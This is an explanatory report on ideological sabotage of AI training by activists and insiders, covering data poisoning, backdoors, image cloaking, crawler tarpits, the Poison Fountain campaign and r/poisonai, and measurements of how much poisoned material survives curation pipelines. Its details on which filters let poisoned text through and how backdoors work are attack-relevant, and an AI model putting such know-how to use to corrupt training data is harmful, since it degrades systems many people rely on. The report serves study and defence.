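# Ideological sabotage of AI training by activists and insiders

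## What is a training pipeline, and what counts as ideological sabotage of it?

Ideological sabotage of AI training means deliberately damaging an AI model for the sake of a cause, by corrupting either the material it learns from or the process of training it. Opponents of AI outside the companies can publish corrupted text, code or images where developers are likely to collect them, and people who work for the companies can interfere from inside. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known attacks through training data were made in 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008, against spam filters. The problem has become more pressing with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from trillions of words, many of them from the open web, and no company has enough staff to read them all.

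### From web page to finished model

A training pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a finished model: collection, filtering, pretraining, post-training and testing. The companies with the strongest models publish little about theirs. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of mid-sized models, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document in *Olmo 3*. For commercial models, the main public source is a short summary of training content that European Union law requires. These summaries are uneven, and *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an August 2026 review by the Irish research group AIAL, criticised some of them for leaving unclear which models they covered.

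Collection is the stage most open to outsiders. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages gathered automatically by OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot. It also lists material from partner organisations, conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex where users' settings allow it, text generated by OpenAI's other models, and work by vendors and hired professionals. The text alone comes to more than 10 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources. It adds datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where the public can post code and data, along with physical texts that the company acquired and data from its employees' use of internal models.

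Anyone with a website or a public code repository can publish material that a crawler may collect, and an ordinary user can contribute a conversation. But there is a delay between collection and release. GPTBot's collection for GPT-6 Astra ended around May 2026, and the model reached the European market on 3 September, so a page published in July could have got into that model only by some other route.

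The next stage is curation, in which developers filter raw data and remove duplicates before training. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually extract plain text, then discard repeated pages and documents so that the model does not memorise them, and then screen out material that fails safety rules. Real pipelines add more steps. For the 20.7 trillion tokens behind the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), engineers blocked web domains they knew to be malicious and trained two smaller models to grade and sort what remained. The Olmo 3 team built a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, so at least a third of the cleaned text never reached the model.

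Only staff set these rules, and outsiders mostly have to guess at them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, argues that people who poison public data cannot control whether it survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the effect they wanted. The report calls this approach "spray and pray".

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, the model works through the corpus predicting each next token, and the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, including two short final phases on chosen material, one of 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the other on long documents. Website owners can no longer influence training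 at this stage, but staff can, because they control the code, the settings and the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, points out that insiders already have the legitimate access that an outside attacker would first have to gain. It also mentions an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged model training. Developers do have one protection that takes little effort, which is to save snapshots of the model during training and record how well each performs, so Banerjee and Aarne expect sudden damage to the weights to be noticeable.

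A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training shapes how it behaves, using feedback and a smaller, chosen set of data. The Olmo 3 team did this in about nine days. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then attempted tasks and received rewards for good results. Other recipes have more steps. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight, ending with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which its developers kept for open-ended work where no automatic check can tell a good answer from a bad one.

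Post-training again involves people outside the permanent staff. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes hiring workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI pays experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Banerjee and Aarne hold that poisoning this stage generally takes insider access because most of the data is private, though they make an exception for feedback that companies gather from users. Contractors make the distinction between insiders and outsiders even less clear, because they are outside the company but their judgments go straight into the training data. NIST also counts post-training among the stages that poisoning can reach, because developers may seek data from large numbers of people.

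Testing runs alongside the other stages, though most diagrams put it last. Anthropic tests snapshots during training as well as the final version, mostly in-house and partly through external evaluators. Testers do not normally change the model, but they can influence what the company notices, and so whether it releases the model or goes back a step.

### Two things a poisoner might want

Data poisoning means deliberately putting harmful or false material into a model's training data. NIST distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model itself, as an employee or supplier might. An attacker may poison data to achieve either of two results, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

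A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an early experiment on image classifiers, the kind of software that could read road signs for a car. The software did well on ordinary test pictures, but a simple visual mark made it misread a stop sign. A driver or tester who never saw the mark would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

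General degradation makes a model worse across ordinary use, with no trigger. For example, a coding assistant trained on enough faulty code makes more mistakes for every programmer who uses it. NIST classifies such attacks as damage to a system's availability. Banerjee and Aarne call them "model sabotage" and use "subversion" for backdoors and other planted behaviour. This report uses "sabotage" in its broader, ordinary sense, which includes a backdoor planted in protest.

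An activist who wants AI to fail would more naturally try to degrade a model, but degradation is relatively easy to detect because developers measure performance all the time. A backdoor can stay inactive through testing, but it leaves the product working normally for nearly everyone. Researchers disagree about whether any real attacker has managed to plant one. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not appeared in the wild, whereas Banerjee and Aarne count a lone researcher's tampering with a Chinese model in 2025 as a real case.

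Some poisoning fits neither description well. A model that favours one party's view of events has no trigger and may be as capable as before. Banerjee and Aarne class such a slant as a mild form of subversion, and think evaluators can usually find it by asking the model many political questions. People disagree about whether the slant counts as damage, which is one reason to treat it separately from degradation.

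### Changing the model and changing the answer

Reports of "poisoned AI" often describe something other than sabotage of training. In August 2026, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* described coordinated misinformation groups, including a Reddit community with 46,000 followers, and an AI search summary on DuckDuckGo stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary is not evidence that anybody damaged a model.

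A search assistant of this kind uses retrieval, which means it looks up live web pages and adds their text to the user's question before the model writes a reply. This does not change the model's weights, so if the false page disappears, or the search engine stops ranking it, the next answer can be right. Without the search tool, the same model would never have received the claim. Poisoned training data takes longer to work because a model must first be trained on it, but any effect is stored in the weights and is therefore present in every copy of the model.

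Developers rely on the same separation. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces part of the standing instructions that accompany each conversation with Claude Opus 5. In them, Anthropic tells the model about an export-controls dispute that it could not have learned about in training, because the dispute began after its training data ended. Anthropic also tells the model to search for newer information where it can.

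A page that fools a search assistant today may also end up in next year's crawl for training data. But a screenshot of a bad search summary isn't enough to show that a false claim has entered the model. Someone would have to turn search off, ask again, and rule out that the model made the mistake on its own.

### What makes sabotage ideological

The definition has two parts, motive and act. The saboteur must be acting for a cause, such as stopping AI development, defending artists' work or preventing environmental harm. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the Poison Fountain project's statement of such a motive: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Sabotage for money, out of a personal grievance or on behalf of a foreign state falls outside the definition, even if the technique is identical.

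The act must damage the model or its training, and it may be covert or open. A person who corrupts a dataset and says so the next morning has still sabotaged it. Openly damaging something else for the same cause is related but does not count. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid* that members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion attacked the site of a future Microsoft data centre in July 2026. The attack was sabotage, or an attempt at it, and plainly ideological, but it did not touch a training pipeline.

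A saboteur lets the developer go on believing that the data or the work is sound. Most resistance to AI involves no such deception, so it isn't sabotage. An engineer who refuses to work on a model, or goes on strike, withdraws labour. A publisher who sues asks a court to decide. A whistleblower reveals what a company is doing but doesn't tamper with the model. A website owner who blocks crawlers withholds data, usually through a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their crawlers are built to respect this file, in Anthropic's case "where appropriate".

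*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021), an academic framework for public pressure on technology companies, similarly distinguishes between data strikes, in which people withhold or delete their data, data poisoning, and giving data to a competitor whose conduct the givers prefer. It judges that poisoning carries the heaviest ethical and legal burden of the three, because it is inherently deceptive and can make the service worse for other users. It also notes that poisoning becomes a strike if the company detects and deletes the poisoned data, since the company has then only lost data. According to the paper, whether an instance looks like political dissent or sabotage depends on the society and the particulars of the case.

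Motives are harder to classify than acts. Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign intelligence service, and they note that the last overlaps with state action. One person can have all three motives. An employee who thinks the technology is dangerous may also have just missed a promotion, and an illustrator who alters pictures to spoil a model may both object to AI on principle and want to be paid. It makes sense to call an act ideological when there is evidence that commitment to a cause was a main reason for it, and otherwise to leave the motive open, as will often be necessary when a company has released few details.

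### What a campaign would need

Intent and a working technique are not enough to make a campaign matter. Four conditions have to hold together.

The number of people that sabotage requires depends on its aim and on who they are, and one insider may be enough. Vincent and colleagues think a small group of poisoners could have a large effect, and cite experiments in which changing a classifier took less than 1 per cent of its training set. However, 1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 100 billion tokens. They also expect that many people will lack the skills, time or bandwidth to take part.

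Ideological sabotage of training requires access to the data. Outsiders have that access only if a crawler collects their material, the filters let it through and the developer chooses it for the final mix. Insiders may have access through their jobs, though not necessarily to every stage.

The material must also affect the model. Material can be in a training corpus without changing anything a user would notice, so showing that a developer collected it proves only the second condition.

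Finally, the effect has to outlast the developer's response. A company that finds the damage can remove the data, go back to an earlier snapshot or train again, and Vincent and colleagues expect a constant arms race in which any technique may become outdated. As a rough guide to the cost of starting over, the whole Olmo 3 run took 56 days, and Ettinger and colleagues put the computing at $2.75 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A frontier model would cost far more. This condition is especially hard to meet for anyone hoping to degrade a model in general, because the developer will probably also notice any damage large enough for the public to notice, and can then start to repair it.

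## Who has tried to poison AI training data as a protest?

Data poisoning began as a security problem, and researchers mostly thought of the attackers as cheats. In a "shilling" attack, for example, someone submits false ratings to a shopping site so that its recommendation software will favour certain products. Vincent and colleagues saw that the public could use the same methods against technology companies, and their 2021 framework is an early source for the idea of poisoning as protest. They credit Kulynych and colleagues, who had earlier proposed "protective optimization technologies" that would let people contest or subvert automated systems that affect them, in some cases by poisoning the data.

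Vincent and colleagues treat clicking, rating, liking and posting as a kind of labour that produces data companies need. They define "data leverage" as the power people have because computing technologies depend on their data. A group exerts this power when it influences a company by using data to harm the company's technology or help a competitor's, or by threatening to do either. On this view, the public could interfere with search engines, recommendation systems and image classifiers until their owners made concessions on privacy, labour rights, environmental damage or the division of profits.

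In this framework, poisoning is a bargaining tactic, much like a strike. The group must therefore make a demand that the company could meet, and be able to stop once the company meets it. Some of the later campaigns make no such demand.

The framework also helps explain why protesters might spoil data instead of withholding it. Each extra batch of data improves a model less than the last, so a company that loses a small share may hardly notice. Vincent and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents were interested in changing or giving up their use of a technology to protest against a company, and 30 per cent were already doing so. But people find it hard to leave services they value, and a strike by a minority removes only a minority of the data. False data may do more damage per person, although crude methods, such as giving random ratings to many items, can be much less effective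 than sophisticated ones.

Generative AI then gave new groups a reason to protest. Vincent and colleagues mainly considered a platform's users, who can stop using it. Illustrators and website owners often can't withdraw in this way, because a developer may collect their work from the open web even if they never use the finished model.

### Artists and image cloaking

Artists were the first large group to take up tools that interfere with AI training. These tools use image cloaking, which makes small changes to a picture that are meant to stop or mislead models trained on it. The two best known are Glaze, released in March 2023, and Nightshade, released in January 2024, both made by researchers at the University of Chicago.

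Glaze is designed to counter style mimicry, in which someone trains an image generator on an illustrator's work and then produces new pictures in the same style. It alters the illustrator's images in ways that are hard for a person to see but that lead the model to learn a different style. Nightshade is more aggressive, because its changes lead the model to learn something false about what a picture shows, so that a later request for one kind of object produces another. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI, summarises the Nightshade developers' main result, which is that fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator.

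That is a small number of pictures, but it is only enough for one prompt. A group that wanted to spoil an image generator for ordinary use would have to repeat the work for many subjects, so the result is closer to a targeted attack than to general degradation.

Nightshade fits the definition of sabotage much better than Glaze does. An artist who uses Glaze mainly wants to keep a model from copying her own work, and if the tool works, the model's other users lose very little. Nightshade can affect anyone who types a prompt it has corrupted. But an artist may well use it defensively too, hoping that developers will learn to leave her pictures alone.

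People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release. This shows strong interest among artists and others, but not how many of them used it on their pictures, how many published the results, or whether any developer trained on those pictures.

There is also good reason to doubt how long the protection lasts. Zhang and colleagues cite later research by Hönig and colleagues, who found that simple preprocessing, such as upscaling a picture, weakens the protection. Other researchers found that it also weakens when developers adapt their training methods. The artist is at a disadvantage because she has to publish first. She cannot strengthen the cloak on copies that other people already have, while a developer can keep those copies and try each new method of removing it.

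This objection is more damaging to Glaze than to Nightshade. Someone who wants to imitate a particular illustrator has a strong motive to clean a few dozen pictures, and one successful attempt is enough to defeat the protection. A company that trains on billions of images may not bother to process them all for the sake of a few cloaked ones, so some poison could get through even though a remedy exists. But a large developer may already resize or otherwise process its images for unrelated reasons, which might weaken the cloak unintentionally.

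Supporters of AI art have run their own informal tests. Zhang and colleagues searched the Reddit forums where people defend or debate AI and found 31 posts that mentioned removing, bypassing or training on cloaked images. Of these, 14 reported a removal tool, some code, or a training test in which the cloak failed. Elsewhere, a user claimed that new image models learn from cloaked pictures without trouble. Such posts are weak evidence, since people are more likely to write about a cloak that failed than one that worked. Still, if cloaking were hindering many people who train image models, one would expect more posts complaining about it.

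Zhang and colleagues counted 14 posts in pro-AI forums that criticised cloaking, poisoning or similar tools. Six questioned whether the tools worked, two said artists were free to use them, and none opposed their use in principle.

### Website owners who block or trap crawlers

Website owners have mostly chosen to withhold their data. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues also cite research on C4, a public collection of web text that developers use for pretraining. Between 2023 and 2024, more than 28 per cent of C4's most actively maintained and important sources became fully restricted to crawlers. Vincent and colleagues would call these data strikes, although some owners may have acted to save bandwidth or sell their content rather than to protest.

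A smaller number of people have set traps called tarpits, which are sites that serve crawlers endless generated pages to waste their time. One called Nepenthes drew considerable press attention when a developer released it in January 2025, and another, Iocaine, appeared the same month. To measure the burden on a crawler, Zhang and colleagues ran Iocaine on their own machines beside an ordinary site built from real text. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. When they stopped it in the tarpit after 1,500 requests, it was still finding more than four new addresses for every page it fetched and had over 5,000 left to visit.

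A tarpit wastes a crawler's time by serving it pages of nonsense. Because this mostly happens before training begins, wasting the crawler's time is not sabotage of a model, but a developer who collected the pages and failed to filter them out would train on nonsense. Some operators may hope for that, while others only want the crawler to go away, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive an operator has.

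### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is the clearest case of a campaign meant to damage AI models. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and an article in the technology publication The Register brought it wider notice in January 2026. Drawing on that article, Landymore reports in Futurism that the project gives website owners corrupted material that they can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. Much of this material is code with logic errors and other bugs.

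When Zhang and colleagues collected the project's output in August 2026, they found text resembling technical documentation as well as code. Three of the researchers checked 322 samples by hand and found at least one false statement, programming error or piece of broken logic in 219 of them, or 68 per cent. The project therefore largely produces what it advertises, although the three researchers found no errors in the rest.

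The project's stated motive is the danger of AI, not copyright. Its members say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped found the field, that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and they conclude that they should damage the machines. A person from the project told The Register that "what's left is weapons," since the technology had already spread around the world and could not be stopped.

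Unlike groups that use data leverage, Poison Fountain's members do not ask companies to pay for data, respect robots.txt or publish safety tests. A company could make them stop only by giving up the technology. Even a company that might have bargained with artists therefore has no reason to bargain with Poison Fountain, and its obvious response is to improve its filters.

The members say regulation alone cannot be the answer because AI is already widely available. That availability also limits what poisoning can do. A page published today cannot damage a model that people have already downloaded, and nobody has to replace a working model with a worse one. At best the campaign could make future models more expensive or less reliable. This might still be worth doing for someone who fears those future models most, but it would only slow the technology down, not remove it.

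A person inside Poison Fountain told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, some of the people building these systems have become alarmed enough to attack them. The source also warned that matters were getting more serious than most people realised. Futurism repeated the claim about the members' jobs and attributed it to The Register's source, but named no members or employers and offered no independent confirmation.

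The claim deserves some caution, because a project seeking recruits benefits if people think experts are behind it, but it isn't absurd. Members who work at AI companies would have an obvious reason to stay anonymous, so the lack of names isn't evidence either way.

Even if AI company employees are behind Poison Fountain, it is not insider sabotage in the usual sense, because its material reaches AI companies through the public web. It has to be collected by the same crawlers and pass the same filters as any other page. An employee might know more than an outsider about how a company selects its data, which could help. But someone who could change the training data or code directly would not need websites to hide links for them.

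### The Reddit forum and the rabies story

The largest group by membership is r/poisonai, a much less solemn Reddit forum for feeding false information to AI systems. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, it began in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers by the summer. Members post invented news under the slogan that they are the world's leading source of accurate information. A typical headline was that US regulators had ruled vanilla soy lattes "legally three bean soup".

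The members' purpose is not entirely clear. Tom's Guide presents the forum as close to an inside joke, meant to show how readily AI systems repeat falsehoods as fact. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the wider movement hopes to feed future systems so much bad material that they become less useful. One ridiculous answer is enough to embarrass a company, but making a model less useful requires lasting damage across many subjects. Some subscribers presumably want both, and many may only be there to read the jokes.

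The forum's best-known success, in June 2026, was the false DuckDuckGo summary about Trump's death. Its members had been circulating a story that Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies. A site called WKNA49 then published an article claiming that Donald Trump had died too, after Vance bit him. According to the article, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Trump that the bite would give him something like superpowers. Tom's Guide dates the article to 7 June and calls WKNA49 an official news channel, but it seems unlikely that an ordinary newsroom produced it.

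By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers at the top of search results, was repeating the story as fact. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), its answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the result, promised further changes and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

Many accounts described this as data poisoning, including the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. In AdNews, Robbie Fordyce of Monash University called poisoning attacks "pretty effective" at influencing how an AI system interprets a situation. This seems right for search summaries, but the same claim about training would need other evidence, because nearly everything known about the rabies answer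 suggests that it came from retrieval.

The timing is the first reason to think so. The false answer appeared at most 18 days after the article, whereas GPT-6 Astra was released in Europe about four months after its web collection ended.

The feature also works by retrieval. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a brief answer from it, and links to one or two sources. A false article that ranks well for a question about Trump's death can therefore go straight into the answer. The odd pairing with ABC News fits this explanation, since a model that receives two pages about the same man may combine them even though only one supports the claim.

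Finally, DuckDuckGo itself was able to correct the answer. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reports that the company relies on models from other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. DuckDuckGo could not retrain Anthropic's model, but it could block the answer or change which pages it showed the models. If the falsehood came from a web page, it would not have needed to retrain the model.

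One person with one web page has had roughly the same effect as r/poisonai with its 45,000 subscribers. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quotes a technology journalist who published a deliberately false page about his own skill at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Claude did not. Some chatbots noted that the page might be a joke, and they seemed to take it more seriously for a while after he added a line saying that it was not satire. Despite the post's title, this again looks like retrieval rather than training-data poisoning, because the answers changed soon after the page did.

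*AI poisoning*, an article on a Polish digital humanities blog (Wilkowski, 2026), gives a similar example from Google's AI Overviews, which in February was still describing Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, a Cantonese-speaking cat in a top hat. Wilkowski accepts that such tricks expose the limits of AI systems, but finds it hard to regard them as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. Other writers have defended poisoning as civil disobedience, a moral argument that does not depend on how well a particular trick works. Wilkowski's point is still a strong practical criticism, because the rabies answer embarrassed a search company that trains none of the models it uses, and it did nothing for artists.

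The forum could still affect training later. Dellinger cites a report that Reddit is becoming one of the sources AI systems cite most often, and a developer that values Reddit for search may also value it for training.

### How many people take part

Subscriber counts and downloads are poor measures of participation because people can subscribe or download without poisoning anything. Zhang and colleagues have made the most careful attempt at a better measure. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, made between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 15 June 2026. Four of the communities were large general forums about AI, 15 existed to oppose AI, and the other six existed to defend it or argue about it.

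Zhang and colleagues first searched the posts for the names of 46 known tools and actions and found 23,913 candidates. They then used a language model to separate posts that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI from those that only mentioned a tool in passing. The model put 3,312 posts in the first group, and its classifications agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample. The researchers call these 3,312 posts "actions", but the count includes questions about Nightshade and leaves out people who cloak their pictures without posting about it.

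Of the 3,312 posts, 151 (4.6 per cent) concerned data poisoning, or about one in every 6,200 posts in the whole collection. The researchers also counted how often people named particular tools, which suggests what people discussed instead.

| Kind of tool or action | Mentions in forums for, against or debating AI | Mentions in general AI forums |
|---|---|---|
| Image cloaking | 887 | 66 |
| Detecting AI-made content | 81 | 837 |
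| Blocking crawlers | 58 | 82 |
| Boycotts and moving to other sites | 75 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 66 | 4 |
| Crawler tarpits | 31 | 8 |
| Legal action and petitions | 22 | 4 |
| Opting out of training | 12 | 5 |

The 4.6 per cent figure is low partly because the total includes many posts that have little to do with protest. In the general forums, 924 of the 1,634 posts were about detecting AI-made content, and many of these dealt with essays, assignments and plagiarism. In the 21 forums devoted to the conflict over AI, poisoning made up about 7 per cent of the posts about actions.

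The share of posts about poisoning depends even more on how one classifies Nightshade. It poisons image generators, but it does so by altering pictures, so Zhang and colleagues counted most posts about it as image cloaking. Adding all the cloaking posts to the poisoning posts raises the share from 4.6 to about 23 per cent. That overestimates poisoning, because nearly half of the cloaking mentions were of Glaze, which is meant to be protective. Poisoning of text and code seems to have been rare in these forums, and poisoning of images a good deal more common.

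The study also leaves out some relevant people. It covers only 25 Reddit communities, and r/poisonai is not among them. The study period ends ten days before the rabies story became news, so any recruits the story attracted are missing. Because the search relied on the names of tools, it misses most actions that need no tool and could easily overlook a forum that poisons by writing jokes.

People in anti-AI forums talk about cloaking, poisoning and tarpit tools much more often than they use them. Zhang and colleagues looked at 544 posts about these tools. In 59 per cent the writer only discussed a tool, in 31 per cent the writer recommended using one, and in fewer than 8 per cent the writer gave instructions, almost always for image cloaking. The researchers also examined 465 discussions of nine tools, including the comments, and in 57 of them someone claimed to have used a tool. The nine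 tools included Glaze and an AI detector, so the number of people who claimed to be poisoning text or code must have been smaller.

The researchers looked for websites that were publicly serving generated material to crawlers, and narrowed 173 candidates from Reddit to eight. They identify one as an independent deployment of Poison Fountain. There are probably more, since anyone hoping to deceive a crawler has good reason not to announce it on Reddit. Even so, eight is very few compared with the million Cloudflare customers who had chosen to block crawlers. The count also doesn't show whether crawlers stored what these sites served, or whether it survived filtering.

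Of the 175,246 authors in the collection, 2,464 (1.4 per cent) had posted about an action. They were more likely than other authors to have posted something abusive, but mainly because they posted more. When Zhang and colleagues compared authors in the same forum who posted about equally often, those who wrote about actions were less likely to have posted something abusive. Many were just exchanging information about software.

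Members discussed cloaking, poisoning and tarpits more on forums where a larger share of the abuse was aimed at people who use or defend AI than on forums where it was mostly about AI systems and companies. One might expect the reverse if hostility to AI companies were driving people to sabotage. The pattern is probably because the first group of forums is largely about art, where illustrators quarrel with people who generate pictures, and cloaking is the tool illustrators know. The comparison covers only 15 forums, and three-quarters of the posts behind it concern cloaking, so it provides little evidence about who poisons text.

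The best evidence about participation in text and code poisoning comes from Poison Fountain's own Reddit forum, which the project's developer created in February 2026. By mid-June it had 306 discussions. The developer had written 53.6 per cent of the 291 opening posts whose author was known and 22.9 per cent of the 3,182 comments, and had announced 11 new versions of the software. In about 40 per cent of the discussions someone claimed that the poison worked, and in about 16 per cent someone expressed doubt. The public forum was largely one person's work, although Futurism had described a project with several members, and others may have been working privately.

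Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisoning by opponents of AI depends on a few developers who maintain a shared service, while most participants promote it, discuss it or question it. Vincent and colleagues foresaw that most people would lack the skill to poison data well, and a shared service gets around this problem. One capable person can improve it for every website that uses it, and the websites' owners don't need to understand how it works. But the campaign then relies on that person continuing, and it has to recruit in public, where AI companies can read its posts. Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI companies read these posts and use them to find material to keep out of their training data.

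## Does poisoned material on the web reach training data?

Some poisoned web material does reach training data, though researchers have so far traced only a small amount. Outsiders can follow a page from crawler to dataset only when the dataset is built in public, so nearly all the evidence comes from Common Crawl and public datasets that researchers have made from it.

### An early demonstration

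In most early research on data poisoning, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied what happened to the model. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get material into a dataset. They examined ten public datasets, mostly large collections of captioned images.

The maintainers of these datasets had published lists of links, not the pictures themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who downloaded the pictures later might not get the ones the maintainers had seen. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an outsider could have taken control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

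Wikipedia had a related problem because developers usually train on periodic copies of it, and a copy can include vandalism that editors remove from the live site soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an outsider could have altered 6.5 per cent of the English articles in one copy. They said a real attacker would probably alter fewer, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

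The researchers altered nothing themselves, but they looked for signs that someone else had. They found one suspicious case in two of the image datasets. It turned out that a speculator had bought a web address and was showing an advertisement in place of every picture.

After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added a digital fingerprint for each image, so that download software can discard any image that has changed. The researchers also built this check into the most popular download tool and told Wikipedia about its weakness. But of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though many had presumably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no fingerprints.

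In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners published guidance on protecting AI training data. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the agencies warned of both weaknesses.

Fingerprints can reveal a corrupted page only if there is a trusted original to compare it with. Common Crawl has no such original, because nobody vets pages before the archive stores them. This matters more for protest campaigns, since anyone can publish a corrupted page and wait for a crawler to collect it.

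### Poisoned pages in a public archive

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for such pages. They downloaded every page it held from the eight websites they had identified on Reddit as publicly serving generated material to crawlers, and counted only those that contained a tool's output.

Three of the eight sites had such pages in the archive. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl captured their output 704 times and stored 564 distinct documents. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a tarpit that a blogger built, and 14 from Poison Fountain. Poison Fountain, the campaign with the clearest intention of damaging models, produced about 2.5 per cent of the documents, and nearly all the rest was nonsense from tarpits.

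All three sites belonged to the developers of the tools. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent deployment of Poison Fountain. Of the other four sites, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only refusals, one served ordinary blog pages, and Common Crawl had stored the last without its generated text. Poison Fountain relies on volunteers to spread its material. The study found no volunteer's site that had got any into the archive, but one deployment is a very small sample.

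The figure of 564 also underestimates the total in the archive. The researchers checked two more sites run by the developer of Iocaine and found another 4,353 documents. They left these out of the main count because no Reddit post in their collection had disclosed the sites. With them included, one developer accounts for 88.5 per cent of the total, so a single additional site could change the total considerably.

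A page in Common Crawl does not necessarily reach a training set, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, a large public dataset of cleaned web text for pretraining. FineWeb's pages run only to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so of the three sources only Nepenthes could have appeared in it. Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages in four of its 2025 crawls. Two of those crawls contained 36 of the pages, and the researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents drawn from those two.

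The researchers found one Nepenthes page. Its text included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and its timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. They had expected to find about one, because FineWeb's filters kept 3 per cent of archived Nepenthes pages in a separate test.

A released pretraining dataset of 443 million documents contained one page of nonsense from an anti-AI tool, which shows that such material can get in without help from anyone inside a company. One page among that many seems very unlikely to do any harm.

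### What the filters keep

Reddit users who discuss these tools disagree about whether the output would survive curation. Zhang and colleagues read 43 discussions containing testable claims. In 11, someone asserted the material would pass the filters, and in 16, someone expected the filters to remove it.

The researchers tested this by running the material through four public curation pipelines. Three were the web-text pipelines used to build the public datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. The fourth was the pipeline for StarCoder2, a model trained on code. They used nearly 2,000 samples they collected from Poison Fountain in August 2026, about half text and half code, and pages they generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine. The table shows how much of the text each pipeline kept.

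| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

How much of Poison Fountain's text passes filtering depends mostly on which pipeline a developer uses. C4's pipeline kept about half of it, and DCLM-baseline's kept one document in a thousand. DCLM-baseline's pipeline is very strict, and it also rejected almost 99 per cent of a sample from FineWeb, whose pages another pipeline had already accepted. Its low figure for Poison Fountain is therefore not evidence that it detected the errors.

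Poison Fountain's text passed the filters in two of the pipelines more often than unfiltered web pages did. This comparison is less alarming than it looks, because a raw crawl contains much that these pipelines were never meant to keep. Pages from the blogger's tarpit passed even more often, with 69.1 per cent of its archived pages passing FineWeb's filters and 63.6 per cent passing C4's.

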